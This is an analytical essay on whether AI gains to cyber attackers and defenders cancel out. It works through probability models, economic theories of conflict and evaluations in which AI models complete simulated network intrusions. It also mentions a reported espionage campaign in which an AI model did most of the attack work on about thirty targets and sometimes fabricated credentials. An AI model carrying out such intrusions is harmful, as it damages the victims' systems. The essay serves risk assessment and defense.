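# Why equal AI gains for attackers and defenders may not cancel out

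## The claim that equal gains for attackers and defenders cancel out

An AI model that reads code well can find security flaws in it. Knowing about a flaw is as useful to a criminal who wants to break into the software as to the company that wants to repair it, so anyone deciding whether to release such a model must weigh both effects. Suppose testers establish that the model doubles the rate at which criminals find flaws and does the same for security teams. An assessor estimating how much risk the model adds offsets one doubling against the other and records no net change.

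An assessor who subtracts the defenders' gain from the attackers' gain is using two test results to draw a conclusion about how much harm people will suffer. That step needs an argument, even if the subtraction seems fair.

Uplift is the improvement an AI model makes to what a person or group can do. Measured uplift is the uplift found in a test or study, while the realised effect is the change in actual harm that follows, such as losses caused or prevented in a year. Assessors give a model defensive credit when they lower its estimated risk because it also helps defenders. Symmetric crediting gives a unit of measured defensive uplift the same weight as a unit of measured offensive uplift, so that equal amounts cancel.

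In software, a vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, an exploit is a working way to use it, and a patch is a change that removes it. The research group Epoch AI explains in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* (2026) that finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate abilities, and that an attacker needs both. A defender often doesn't need an exploit but has to write the patch and get it installed.

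### What a measured uplift is

A controlled trial is the cleanest way to measure uplift. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the research institute RAND ran for the UK's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. The researchers set a series of hacking challenges for 157 people, some novices and some with technical training, and gave half of the participants leading AI models of 2025. On the easiest complete attack, the uplift, or the increase in completion rate from AI access, was 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants.

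The figures are also uncertain. Most of the estimates for completing a whole attack were statistically insignificant, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. Among those who completed a challenge, novices worked 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences could also be due to chance. The models' safeguards lowered the figures too. Half of the people with AI access encountered refusals, and 40 percent of those had to ask three or more further times. The 18-point figure therefore describes the particular people, models and tasks tested, and includes the effect of refusals.

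Newer models surpassed that result within months. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on the same challenges with models available in April 2026. It solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, on instructions that contained no meaningful security knowledge. Human participants using a chatbot had struggled with the harder challenges for up to eight hours.

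Neither exercise measured how much the same models help defenders. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that tests of offense alone leave out a "counterbalancing uplift", but they do not estimate its size. The tests also don't measure how much damage attackers would do in practice, which depends on how many people attempt attacks, how often they try, how likely they are to succeed against a system whose owners are watching it, and how much each successful attack harms the victim. The RAND challenges used vulnerable systems that nobody was defending.

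Measured uplift still affects decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviews the documents in which AI companies set out how they will manage severe risks. It quotes a developer whose threshold for dangerous cyber capability is "material uplift" over what public tools already offer, to be assessed by trials of this kind. The review faults the developer for never specifying how much uplift is material. An assessor applying such a threshold has a measure of offensive uplift but no agreed scale for judging it, and would find it tempting to check whether defensive uplift offsets it.

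### The case for symmetric crediting

There is a good case for the claim that equal gains cancel out, partly because attack and defense draw on overlapping abilities. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, report that Anthropic did not train that model specifically to hack. Its skill came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, which made it better at both patching vulnerabilities and exploiting them. Introducing Project Glasswing, its program for giving selected defenders access to the model, Anthropic argues that the abilities that make such models dangerous also make them "invaluable for finding and fixing flaws". *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal for giving defenders better access to AI than attackers get, uses the example of an AI system that carries out penetration tests, which are trial break-ins. The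 system shows a network's owner where the network is weak, and would show an intruder the same thing. If one ability helps both sides, it seems arbitrary to count a model's help to attackers against it and ignore its help to defenders.

Defenders also outnumber attackers, because nearly everyone with a computer has something to protect and few people attack. They share what they learn, so after one victim spots a technique, everyone's antivirus software can soon detect it. If a model helps each person by the same amount, the total gain should be larger for defenders.

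The most persuasive argument for counting defensive gains comes from older tools. A fuzzer is a program that feeds another program many random inputs and watches for crashes, which often point to vulnerabilities. Carlini and colleagues recall that when fuzzers first came into wide use, people worried that attackers would use them to find flaws faster, and attackers did. Fuzzers are now a routine part of securing open-source software. An assessor who counted only harm would have seen that fuzzers clearly helped attackers and advised against release. By the same reasoning, the assessor would have rejected penetration testing tools, vulnerability scanners and every other useful security tool, so the reasoning must be flawed.

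That argument shows that defensive credit must be greater than zero, but not that it should be one for one. It is hard to find anyone who argues for exactly that rate, and the people who come nearest think defenders gain *more*. The security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024) argues in *AI + Cyber and the Security Dilemma* that language models offer "significantly more uplift for defenders than attackers", because defense has been expensive and offense cheap. The reasoning seems to be that a tool that saves skilled labor helps most where costs are higher.

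Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, reached a similar view from experience. One release of Firefox in April 2026 contained fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had identified. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* explains why this should favor defense in the long run. As long as skilled humans could find bugs that machines missed, an attacker could spend months looking for a single one, and the defender had no affordable way to find them all. Once machines can find the same bugs cheaply, that advantage shrinks, and the number of bugs in a program like Firefox is finite. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed, on the assumption that defenders can patch and get the patches to users quickly. (A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's makers did not know about.)

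If these writers are right, crediting both sides equally is cautious, because it understates defenders' gains and still gives a net result of zero. This is a better defense of the subtraction than the appeal to fairness, though it depends on a forecast about defenders rather than on two test scores being equal.

### Four assumptions behind the subtraction

Equal measurements imply unchanged harm only with some help. The assessor has to assume that:

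1. both gains are in the same unit;
2. both turn into realised effects at the same rate;
3. both arrive at the same time;
4. both fall on the same targets.

Gains stated as percentages can look comparable even when they measure different things. Suppose an industry faces 100 attempted break-ins a year and stops 80, so 20 succeed. An AI model then doubles the number of attempts to 200 and makes the defenders "twice as good". If that means they stop twice as many attempts, they stop 160 and 40 succeed, so harm doubles. If it means each attempt is half as likely to succeed, 10 percent of the 200 succeed, which is 20 again, and the gains cancel out. Both are natural readings of "twice as good", but only the second supports the assessor's claim.

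Attack and defense also consist of different tasks. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Andrew Lohn, 2025) points out that cracking a password is different from creating one, and that slipping a malicious edit into code is different from recognising it. There is no fixed way to convert a doubling in performance on one task into an equivalent gain on the other. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tries to put both on one scale by valuing the work of AI attackers and AI defenders in dollars, but the dollar value of work in a test is not a direct measure of losses avoided.

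*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports on contests in which AI agents attack their opponents' systems while defending their own. When the researchers counted a defense as successful only if it also kept the system running, they found no statistically significant difference between attack and defense success. They interpreted this as near-parity, and it is the best experimental support for the claim that equal gains cancel out. But failing to detect a difference is weaker evidence than demonstrating equality, and the result depended on what the researchers counted as a successful defense. They limit the finding to this kind of contest and call for test environments that include the difficulties of real patching.

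Attackers and defenders may also differ in how much of their measured uplift has an effect in practice. Schneier's endorsement depends on patches reaching users, and Rohlf concedes that the best defenses do nothing if people don't adopt them. Attackers lose some of their uplift too, since a break-in that works on an undefended practice system may fail against a watchful owner. Analysts can express these losses as a discount, a factor between 0 and 1 that converts measured uplift into the part expected to have an effect in practice. Crediting both sides symmetrically assumes that their discounts are equal, which nobody should expect without evidence.

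Even optimists about defense doubt that attackers and defenders will gain at the same time. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the end but allow that attackers could be ahead in the short term if AI companies release models carelessly. Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, expect attackers to gain more in the short term and think a coordinated effort could later tip the balance toward defenders. Gains that are equal over ten years can still mean several years of extra losses followed by several years of savings. Even if these add up to zero, a firm that fails in the second year doesn't receive the later savings.

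Attackers and defenders also have different targets. Mozilla's 271 fixes protect people who run an up-to-date Firefox, but a criminal with a similar model can attack something else. Yet each fix also protects every user who installs it, potentially millions of people, so a test that scores it as one flaw found and one flaw fixed will badly understate what the defender achieved. Because the assumptions can fail in either direction, an estimate of zero net effect may be too low or too high, and the assessor cannot tell which from the measurements alone.

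### The offense-defense balance

The question of whether attack or defense is easier is much older than AI. Its standard treatment comes from the study of war, in Robert Jervis's *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978). States face a security dilemma when their efforts to protect themselves make their neighbors less safe. Jervis argued that the dilemma's severity depends on whether offense or defense has the advantage and whether defensive weapons differ from offensive ones. In his account, offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. More broadly, the offense-defense balance is how hard or costly a successful attack is compared with a successful defense.

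One of the questions Jervis uses to define the balance between offense and defense is whether one side must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar the other spends on forces that could attack. An assessor who credits attackers and defenders symmetrically assumes the answer is exactly one dollar, with units of uplift in place of money. Jervis also separates the question of which side has the advantage from the question of whether offensive and defensive weapons can be told apart. The argument from shared abilities addresses only the second question, by establishing that an AI model is a weapon whose offensive and defensive forms are hard to tell apart. It doesn't establish which side gets more out of such a weapon, and Jervis allows for either answer.

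Jervis also quotes an early example of the subtraction. A 1903 British army memorandum considered railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. A British line alone would give Britain a defensive advantage, and a Russian line alone would give Russia an offensive one. If both powers built, the advantages "may be held to neutralize each other". Jervis remarks that the memorandum never mentions the possibility that neither side builds, and that this omission strongly biased the analysis. An assessor can make the same mistake with an AI model by comparing a world where both sides have it only with a world where attackers alone have it. The comparison with a world where neither side has it also matters whenever withholding the model is a real option.

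Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), asked the same question about computer networks. Lohn searched the literature on cyber conflict for reasons to think that one side has the advantage, and found nine for each side. Reasons in the same row below do not correspond to each other.

| Arguments that defense has the advantage | Arguments that offense has the advantage |
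|---|---|
| Defenders lay out the digital terrain | Attackers need only one success |
| Defenders can build in resilience | Attackers choose the target |
| Defenders can observe their own networks | Attackers choose the moment |
| Defenders can bring in more computing power on the spot | Attackers choose what to aim for |
| Attackers must get past every layer | Targets are easy to find |
| Defenders outnumber attackers | Defenders must keep systems reliable |
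| Attacks take time | Defenders have more bureaucracy |
| Attacks risk escalation | The same weakness recurs in many systems |
| Attackers lack legitimacy | Many systems depend on a few shared parts |

Lohn asks whether advances in AI would strengthen or weaken each argument, but does not weigh the arguments against each other or decide which side is ahead. Having nine arguments on each side does not show whether either side has the advantage. One side may have the advantage in cost and the other in damage or the power to coerce, so there may be no single overall balance.

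This separates two claims that people often run together, one about who has the advantage now and the other about how AI will change it. Mozilla, Rohlf and *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, all start from the view that attackers have had the advantage so far, but they disagree about AI's effect. Mozilla says that AI favors defenders, Rohlf thinks that language models could end the attackers' advantage, and *Tipping the Scales* warns that AI may widen it. Lohn gives no single answer, because AI will push different parts of cyber conflict in opposite directions. In its summary of the work, CSET adds that defenders could come to gain more from AI than attackers do, but calls that outcome "far from guaranteed".

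A decision to release a model depends on how much the model would change the number of successful attacks. In the invented industry, 20 break-ins succeeded each year before the model arrived. Had the defenders been far better, only 2 might have succeeded. In either case, if attempts double and the chance that each one succeeds halves, the yearly number stays the same. If attempts double and the chance falls by only a quarter, successful break-ins rise by half, from 20 to 30 or from 2 to 3. The starting level affects how many extra victims there are, but not whether the gains cancel. Someone who objects to the subtraction because attackers have the easier job therefore has to show that the easier job makes a given amount of help worth more to attackers.

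## One success against full coverage

Security specialists often say that an attacker has to succeed only once, while a defender has to succeed every time. Lohn lists this among the reasons to think that attackers have the advantage, and *Tipping the Scales* takes it as a starting point. Without a further assumption, though, the arithmetic behind the saying doesn't imply that a given amount of help is worth more to an attacker than to a defender.

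Suppose an attacker makes n attempts to break into an organisation, each with the same chance p of succeeding, and that the outcome of one attempt has no bearing on the others. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all n fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is what remains:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a defender stops 99 percent of attempts, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts will get in at least once about 63 percent of the time. To reduce that chance to 5 percent, the defender could let through only about one attempt in 2,000.

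Now both sides get an AI model. The attacker makes 200 attempts instead of 100, and the defender halves the chance of success on every path into the system. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.995^200, which is still about 63 percent. When the chance of success per attempt, p, is small, the result depends almost entirely on p multiplied by the number of attempts, n. This product is the expected number of successes, and it is 1 both before and after. The defender comes out very slightly ahead, because two attempts at half the chance are slightly less likely to produce a success than one attempt at the full chance. The difference is easier to see when p is large. Two attempts at 50 percent produce at least one success 75 percent of the time, while four attempts at 25 percent do so about 68 percent of the time.

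The saying explains why the starting risk is high, but it does not show that equal uplift favors attack. That would be true only if the "on every path" assumption were wrong.

Suppose the defender's AI model halves an attempt's chance of success on only 80 percent of the paths. The rest might run through an old system that nobody maintains or a supplier's software that the defender can't change. If the attacker spreads 200 attempts evenly, 160 of them each have a 0.5 percent chance and 40 still have a 1 percent chance, and the chance that at least one succeeds rises to about 70 percent. If the attacker can tell which paths the defender has not improved and sends all 200 attempts there, that chance rises to about 87 percent.

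| Situation | Attempts | Chance per attempt | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side has AI | 100 | 1% | 63% |
| Defender improves every path | 200 | 0.5% | 63% |
| Defender improves 80% of paths, attacker spreads attempts evenly | 200 | 0.5% for 160, 1% for 40 | 70% |
| Defender improves 80% of paths, attacker uses only the others | 200 | 1% | 87% |

An attacker with 200 attempts would also succeed 87 percent of the time if the defender had no AI at all. The defender's measured uplift may be real, but it has no effect against this attacker. Extending the improvement from 80 to 95 percent of paths helps little. The success rate for evenly spread attempts falls from 70 to about 65 percent, but the other rate remains 87 percent as long as the attacker has enough unimproved paths to keep trying. The subtraction fails because coverage is incomplete, and the attacker's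 freedom to choose a path makes the problem much worse.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026), an industry paper, compares two ways of reaching a company's data, using numbers it acknowledges are invented. A direct attack on the well-protected database succeeds one time in a billion, while an attack through a developer's personal computer succeeds about 4.5 times in 10,000. Almost all of the company's risk therefore comes from the developer's computer. An AI tool that made the database a thousand times safer would leave the company practically no safer overall, while one that halved the chance of success through the developer's computer would roughly halve the total risk. A defensive gain matters only where an attacker might otherwise have got in, and this holds for a wide range of other numbers.

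### Weakest links and many fronts

Economists studied a version of this problem before it arose in computing. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, asked how much of a shared good a community gets when each member supplies part of it. The usual assumption was that the contributions add up. Hirshleifer pointed out that sometimes the smallest contribution determines the total, which is the weakest-link rule, and sometimes the largest does, which is the best-shot rule. The standard illustration of a weakest link is a ring of dikes around an island, where the sea comes in over the lowest one.

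Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies these rules to computer systems. In the model, each person decides how much effort to put into a system's reliability by weighing their own benefit against the cost. If reliability depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and everyone else relies on it. If reliability depends on the weakest link, the person with the lowest ratio sets it for the whole system, because nobody gains by putting in more effort than that person.

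When the cost of effort varies from person to person, adding people makes an additive system more reliable but a weakest-link system less so, because a larger group is more likely to include someone whose cost is very high. The weakest-link system becomes less reliable only because defenders differ. If they were identical, it would be equally reliable with ten people or ten thousand. An AI tool that halves the cost of effort for everyone makes a weakest-link system more reliable, but it has no effect on reliability if the person with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost doesn't get it.

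Most of Varian's paper models people deciding how much to contribute, with no attacker involved. A short section at the end sets one attacker against one defender, and the outcome depends on the difference between their efforts. The side with lower costs relative to what it stands to gain has the advantage. If that is the defender, the attacker gives up. Halving both sides' costs leaves the comparison unchanged, so equal gains cancel out on a single front.

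*Asymmetric Conflict* (Clark and Konrad, 2007) models an attacker who needs to win on only one front and a defender who must hold them all. In this model, having many fronts puts the defender at a considerable disadvantage. If there are enough fronts, even a defender with an advantage on each one can expect to gain nothing by fighting, and will sometimes surrender without making any effort.

Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018), in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, set out the exact condition for the case where neither side has a built-in advantage. Both sides commit resources to n fronts at the same moment and pay for them whether they win or lose. On each front, the defender's chance of holding is its share of the resources committed there, so a defender who commits three units against one holds 75 percent of the time. Luck on one front is independent of luck on the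 others. The attacker wins a prize worth v_A by taking at least one front, and the defender keeps something worth v_D only by holding all of them. The defender is sure to put up a fight only if

v_D ≥ (n − 1) × v_A

The defender must have at least three times as much at stake as the attacker when there are four fronts, and at least 99 times as much when there are 100. Below that threshold, the defender sometimes commits nothing to any front.

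In an example with four fronts, the defender has five times as much at stake as the attacker. If both sides play as well as they can, the defender holds any one front five times in six, but holds all four only about 48 percent of the time. In this model, halving a side's costs has the same effect as doubling its stake. If AI halves only the attacker's costs, the defender falls below the threshold, surrenders one time in six, and keeps all four fronts only about 26 percent of the time. If AI halves the defender's costs too, the figure returns to 48 percent, so equal help leaves the contest as lopsided as before.

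Suppose instead that AI halves the attacker's costs on all four fronts but the defender's costs on only three. The same model then gives about 41 percent. The attacker responds by committing about 70 percent more to the fourth front than to each of the others. This much richer theory of conflict reaches the same conclusion as the one-line formula.

Whether an attacker should concentrate or spread out depends on how much luck the model includes. When the outcome on each front is partly luck, each extra unit of resources there helps less than the one before, and the attacker's best choice is to attack everywhere. *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2010) describes the opposite case, in which the larger force on a front always wins it. The attacker then strikes at most one front, chosen at random and with unpredictable force, and the defender has to cover all of them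 or none.

Kovenock and colleagues tested both versions on 96 students at Purdue University, who allocated tokens to four "boxes" as attackers or defenders. In the version with luck, theory predicts that attackers will spread their tokens across all four boxes. The students did so less than a quarter of the time, and more than half of the time they attacked at most one box. The researchers suggest that people find it natural to concentrate when a single success is enough. The experiment is weak evidence about criminals, because the participants were students and the boxes were identical, so attackers couldn't look for an easier target. Still, it offers some evidence that opponents don't have to be perfectly calculating to attempt a concentrated attack.

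The most doubtful assumption is that the defender loses everything when one front falls. It fits an electrical grid that a single failure can bring down, but it fits ordinary internet users much less well. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), a Microsoft technical report, observes that most internet users appear to come to no harm in a given year, although nearly all of them must have a weak link somewhere. Its explanation is that someone who attacks millions of people at once has to make money on average. Knowing the name of a customer's dog may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than they are worth.

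### What a failed attempt costs

If attackers have to make money on average, the cost of failure matters as much as the chance of success. Suppose a successful attack brings in $5,000, one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, and each attempt costs $10. An attempt then brings in $5 on average, which is $5 less than it costs, so nobody attacks. If AI lowers the cost to $2, each attempt makes an average profit of $3, and the number of attempts may go from none to as many as there are victims. That jump can't be predicted from a test showing only that the attacker's costs fell to a fifth.

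Defenders can make the attack unprofitable again if they also use AI to cut its success rate to a fifth of what it was, because an attempt then earns $1 on average and costs $2. If the improvement reaches only 80 percent of targets and attackers can't tell which, an average attempt earns $1.80, still less than it costs. Attackers who can tell will go after the other 20 percent, where an attempt still earns $5 but now costs only $2.

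Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that AI is causing exactly this fall in costs. Skilled labor used to be scarce, so criminals either worked hard on a few valuable targets or sent the same crude attack to everyone. An AI agent, a system that carries out a series of steps on its own, can adapt an attack to each of thousands of targets at almost no extra cost. They assume a skilled attacker who mainly lacks labor and cares about total profit rather than any one victim. They argue that this attacker can profit even at low success rates, and that even an AI model's fabrications are no great obstacle. They conclude that defenders should build their own hacking agents and use them under controlled conditions to learn how they will be attacked.

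This position paper doesn't estimate what an attempt costs or earns. It gives a good reason to expect attackers to tolerate failure, but doesn't establish how many unprofitable attacks AI has made profitable. Lohn notes that a failed attempt does an attacker little harm unless it reveals the attacker's techniques or equipment to the defender.

Errors in an AI model's output also hurt attackers less than defenders. The blog post *Why AI's current weaknesses help offense first* describes an attacker who asks a model for twenty options, throws away nineteen and lightly edits the best. It also cites an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. In that campaign, an AI model carried out 80 to 90 percent of the work against roughly thirty targets. It sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret, but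 the attackers could tolerate those errors.

A defender whose model raises twenty alarms, nineteen of them false, has to look into all twenty. If the defender lets the model act on its own, a mistake can shut down a system that people need. Lohn cites a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that grounded airlines in 2024, though no AI model was to blame. An attacker and a defender whose models are right equally often in a test can therefore benefit by quite different amounts in practice, with the defender gaining less because checking the model's output offsets some of the benefit.

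This applies much more to some kinds of defensive work than to others. When a model reports a possible flaw in a program, a defender can often check by running the program. In the blog post's example, Google's Big Sleep system found an exploitable flaw in the widely used database software SQLite, and other tools and human reviewers checked the model's claims. There is no such quick test for whether an employee's odd behavior is an intrusion. The post's conclusion is fairly hopeful. Because defenders control the records of what happens on their networks and the means of enforcing rules there, they can build systems that catch a model's mistakes, and AI "may help attackers first" without helping them most.

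*Tipping the Scales* adds that the cost of running AI models may favor attackers. Older automated security tools cost so little to run that a company could use them on everything it owned. The most capable AI models perform better the longer they run, but longer runs cost more. If the cost also grows with the amount of software to check, defenders may be unable to afford to run the best models on all of it, while an attacker can still afford to search one part thoroughly. AI-driven security would then resemble security that depends on human experts, who have never had enough time to check everything.

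How much this helps an attacker depends on how common flaws are. Suppose a program has 100 parts and each costs $1,000 to search thoroughly, so the defender must spend $100,000 to search them all. If nearly every part contains a flaw, the attacker will probably find one for $1,000. If only one part contains a flaw and the attacker has no idea which, finding it will take about 50 searches on average and cost about half what the defender spends. *Tipping the Scales* describes something like the first case, treating the supply of vulnerabilities in complex software as effectively inexhaustible. Mozilla is optimistic about Firefox because it believes the flaws are finite and machines can find them. The cost argument is strong if the supply of flaws is effectively inexhaustible, but rather weak if Mozilla is right.

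*Tipping the Scales* acknowledges that the price of a given level of AI capability has fallen at least tenfold a year since 2020. At a tenth of the price, the defender in the example could search all 100 parts for $10,000, and a company that could never have paid $100,000 might now afford full coverage. But the attacker can spend the saving on a newer model and search one part more deeply than the defender has searched any of them. Which effect is larger depends on how much more the best models find when they run for longer. *Tipping the Scales* therefore treats the reversal as a possibility to prepare for, and expects it to matter most against well-funded attackers. It holds that AI currently helps defenders on balance.

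### When attempts are not independent

The formula for the probability of at least one success assumes that attempts are independent, but real paths into an organisation overlap. The Cloud Security Alliance concedes that its own model has this limitation, since one stolen password can open several paths and one good defensive measure can close several.

In the extreme case, 100 paths all run through the same piece of software, which has a 1 percent chance of containing a flaw the attacker can use. Either every path is open or none is, so the chance of a break-in is 1 percent, instead of the 63 percent for 100 independent paths. If AI doubles the number of attempts and halves the chance of a usable flaw, these equal gains favor the defender. The chance of a break-in falls to 0.5 percent because extra attempts achieve nothing against software without a usable flaw.

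Most organisations fall somewhere in between. With ten pieces of software that each carry ten of the paths, the chance of a break-in starts at about 10 percent. After AI helps both sides, the chance falls to about 5 percent if the attacker's extra attempts go to the same ten pieces, but stays at about 10 percent if they reach ten new ones. An assessor therefore needs to know how many separate chances AI gives an attacker, because counting attempts overstates the attacker's gain when many of them test the same thing.

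The 87 percent in the first example needs the same correction, because it assumes 200 separate chances on paths that the defender has not improved. If the organisation has only 200 paths, 40 of them unimproved, and retrying a path achieves nothing, an attacker who tries only those 40 gets in about 33 percent of the time, while one who tries all 200 gets in about 70 percent of the time. Concentrating on weak paths helps the attacker only when there are enough of them or when a repeated attempt might turn out differently. Repeated attempts can work on an employee, who may ignore one fraudulent email and fall for the next, but the same attack will fail every time on a server without the relevant flaw.

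Shared software can make break-ins less frequent but more widespread. Suppose 100 organisations each face a 1 percent risk of a break-in. If the risks are independent, one organisation on average suffers a break-in. If the risk instead comes from a component they all share, there is a 99 percent chance that none of them suffers one and a 1 percent chance that all of them do. The average is the same, but a hundred simultaneous break-ins may be much harder to recover from than one. A single repair can also protect all 100, similar to what Kovenock and Roberson call an infrastructure investment, which strengthens every front at once.

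AI could make weaknesses more alike. Lohn observes that if AI systems write a growing share of the world's code, they may repeat the same weakness more systematically than human programmers would. Gaps in protection could also become more alike if many defenders rely on similar models. An attacker who found one gap would then know where to look for others, and would be closer to the attacker in the example who can see which paths remain unimproved. Lohn suggests that developers could ask their AI systems to vary designs, which would be hard to organise among human programmers.

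Attackers and defenders may also find the same flaws, and this overlap may matter more than any other. Lohn imagines a defensive AI system that finds and deals with a million weaknesses, and an attacking system that finds only a thousand. If the defender misses even one of the attacker's thousand, the attacker has a way in. Suppose the million are 99.9 percent of all weaknesses, and the attacker's thousand are drawn at random from the whole. The defender then has about a 63 percent chance of missing at least one of them, despite finding a thousand times as many weaknesses as the attacker.

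But Lohn also considers the case where the better system finds everything the worse one finds, and more. The defender has then already found all of the attacker's thousand flaws, and the attacker needs a model as good as the defender's to succeed. A defender with the better model and time to use it is in a strong position if models tend to find flaws in the same order, easiest first. That lead is worth much less if different models, or different runs of one model, find different flaws. Even then, an attack may need several unknown weaknesses rather than one, and an attacker who fails partway through risks revealing them to the defender.

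## Attacks as chains of steps that defenders can interrupt

Attackers usually have more to do after they get into a network. A gang that wants a large ransom often starts with one employee's computer, then has to reach other machines, gain administrator access and lock files across the whole organisation. Defenders who miss the break-in may still notice the intruder at a later step, so the saying that an attacker has to succeed only once is misleading.

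The defender's dilemma is that an intruder needs to exploit only one victim to compromise an organisation. In *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, the security specialist Richard Bejtlich (2009) named the reply to it the intruder's dilemma, which is that defenders need to detect only one sign of the intruder to start responding. Discovery becomes more likely as an intrusion spreads, because each new machine adds signs that someone might notice. This works only if defenders can see those signs, Bejtlich adds, and security teams often don't control the computers they would need to watch. In *Incident Detection Paradigms*, Bejtlich (2009) argues that intruders generally can't hide perfectly and forever, and he calls it defeatist to think, as some specialists do, that the best intruders are undetectable.

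Lohn collected opposing arguments, including that attackers need only one success and that they must get past every layer. Both can be true of the same network, because an attacker needs only one of many paths to work, but every step along that path has to work. Defense in depth means placing several protections along each path, so that an intruder who gets past one still faces the next.

### The arithmetic of a chain

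Suppose an attack takes k steps, defenders have a chance d of detecting the intruder at each step, and any detection ends the attack. If the detections are independent of each other, the share of attacks that get through is

(1 − d)^k

If an attack takes five steps and defenders have a 20 percent chance of detecting it at each, 33 percent of attacks get through. If AI doubles the chance of detection to 40 percent, only 8 percent do. Even if AI also lets attackers double their attempts from 100 to 200, the expected number of successes falls by about half, from 33 to 16.

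The result depends on the length of the chain:

| Steps in the attack | Successes before AI (100 attempts, 20% detection per step) | Successes after AI (200 attempts, 40% detection per step) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 120 |
| 2 | 64 | 72 |
| 3 | 51 | 43 |
| 5 | 33 | 16 |
| 10 | 11 | 1 |

Whether equal gains favor attackers or defenders also depends on how good the defenders were to begin with. If they detected 5 percent of intruders at each of five steps, and AI doubles both that rate and the number of attacks, from 100 to 200, successful attacks rise from 77 to 118. Doubling a low detection rate barely changes the share of intruders that defenders miss at each step. For a five-step attack, the two doublings favor defense only if the detection rate at each step was above about 11 percent before AI.

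Attackers may also use AI to make their activity harder to detect. If that brings detection back down to 20 percent per step, the doubled attempts produce 66 successes. To break even, attackers have to undo only half of the defenders' improvement, since at 30 percent detection they achieve 34 successes, slightly more than before AI.

The formula's least reliable assumption is that detections are independent. Suppose half of all intruders log in with stolen passwords and behave so much like employees that the defenders' monitoring never notices them. Better detection then helps only against the other half. Of the original 100 attempts, 66 succeed, and of the later 200, 108 succeed. Successes rise by more than 60 percent, whereas the simple formula predicted they would fall by half. This example illustrates Bejtlich's condition, since a defender who can't see part of the network gains little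 from recognising intruders faster elsewhere.

A fall in successful attacks across an industry also means little to an organisation that faces a persistent attacker. By the formula for at least one success, the chance that at least one five-step attack succeeds is 98 percent over ten attempts at the old detection rate and 80 percent over twenty attempts at the new rate.

### What AI models have done on practice networks

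Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can complete whole attacks on practice networks called "cyber ranges". One range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. AISI found that, with the same amount of computing power, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Giving models ten times as much computing power improved their results by up to 59 percent and required no extra skill from the person running them.

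Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026 and completed 22 steps on average, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version finished all 32 steps in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts.

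These networks had no active defenders or defensive tools, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The results therefore show that a model can perform every step, but not that it can do so unnoticed. Even weak detection adds up over 32 steps. If defenders had caught the newer version 5 percent of the time at each step, and each detection had ended the attempt, its success rate would have fallen from 60 percent to about 12 percent.

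AISI has since built a harder range called Zero Energy. Earlier ranges contained a planted weak path, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger controls and no planted path. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

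Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers, but Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the range had no security team and no incident response by humans or AI. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network was smaller and tidier than most real ones, with no cloud services and no real users.

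The result is bad news for anyone who relies on unmonitored layers of protection. Suppose an attack has five steps, and each try at a step has a one in five chance of working. An intruder who gets only one try at each step succeeds about once in 3,000 attacks. An intruder who can keep trying unobserved eventually gets through, provided that each new try has a fresh chance of working. But if every failed try carries a 10 percent chance of discovery and removal, only about 19 percent of attacks succeed. Zero Energy's layers faced two very patient attackers, and the range had nobody to discover and remove them.

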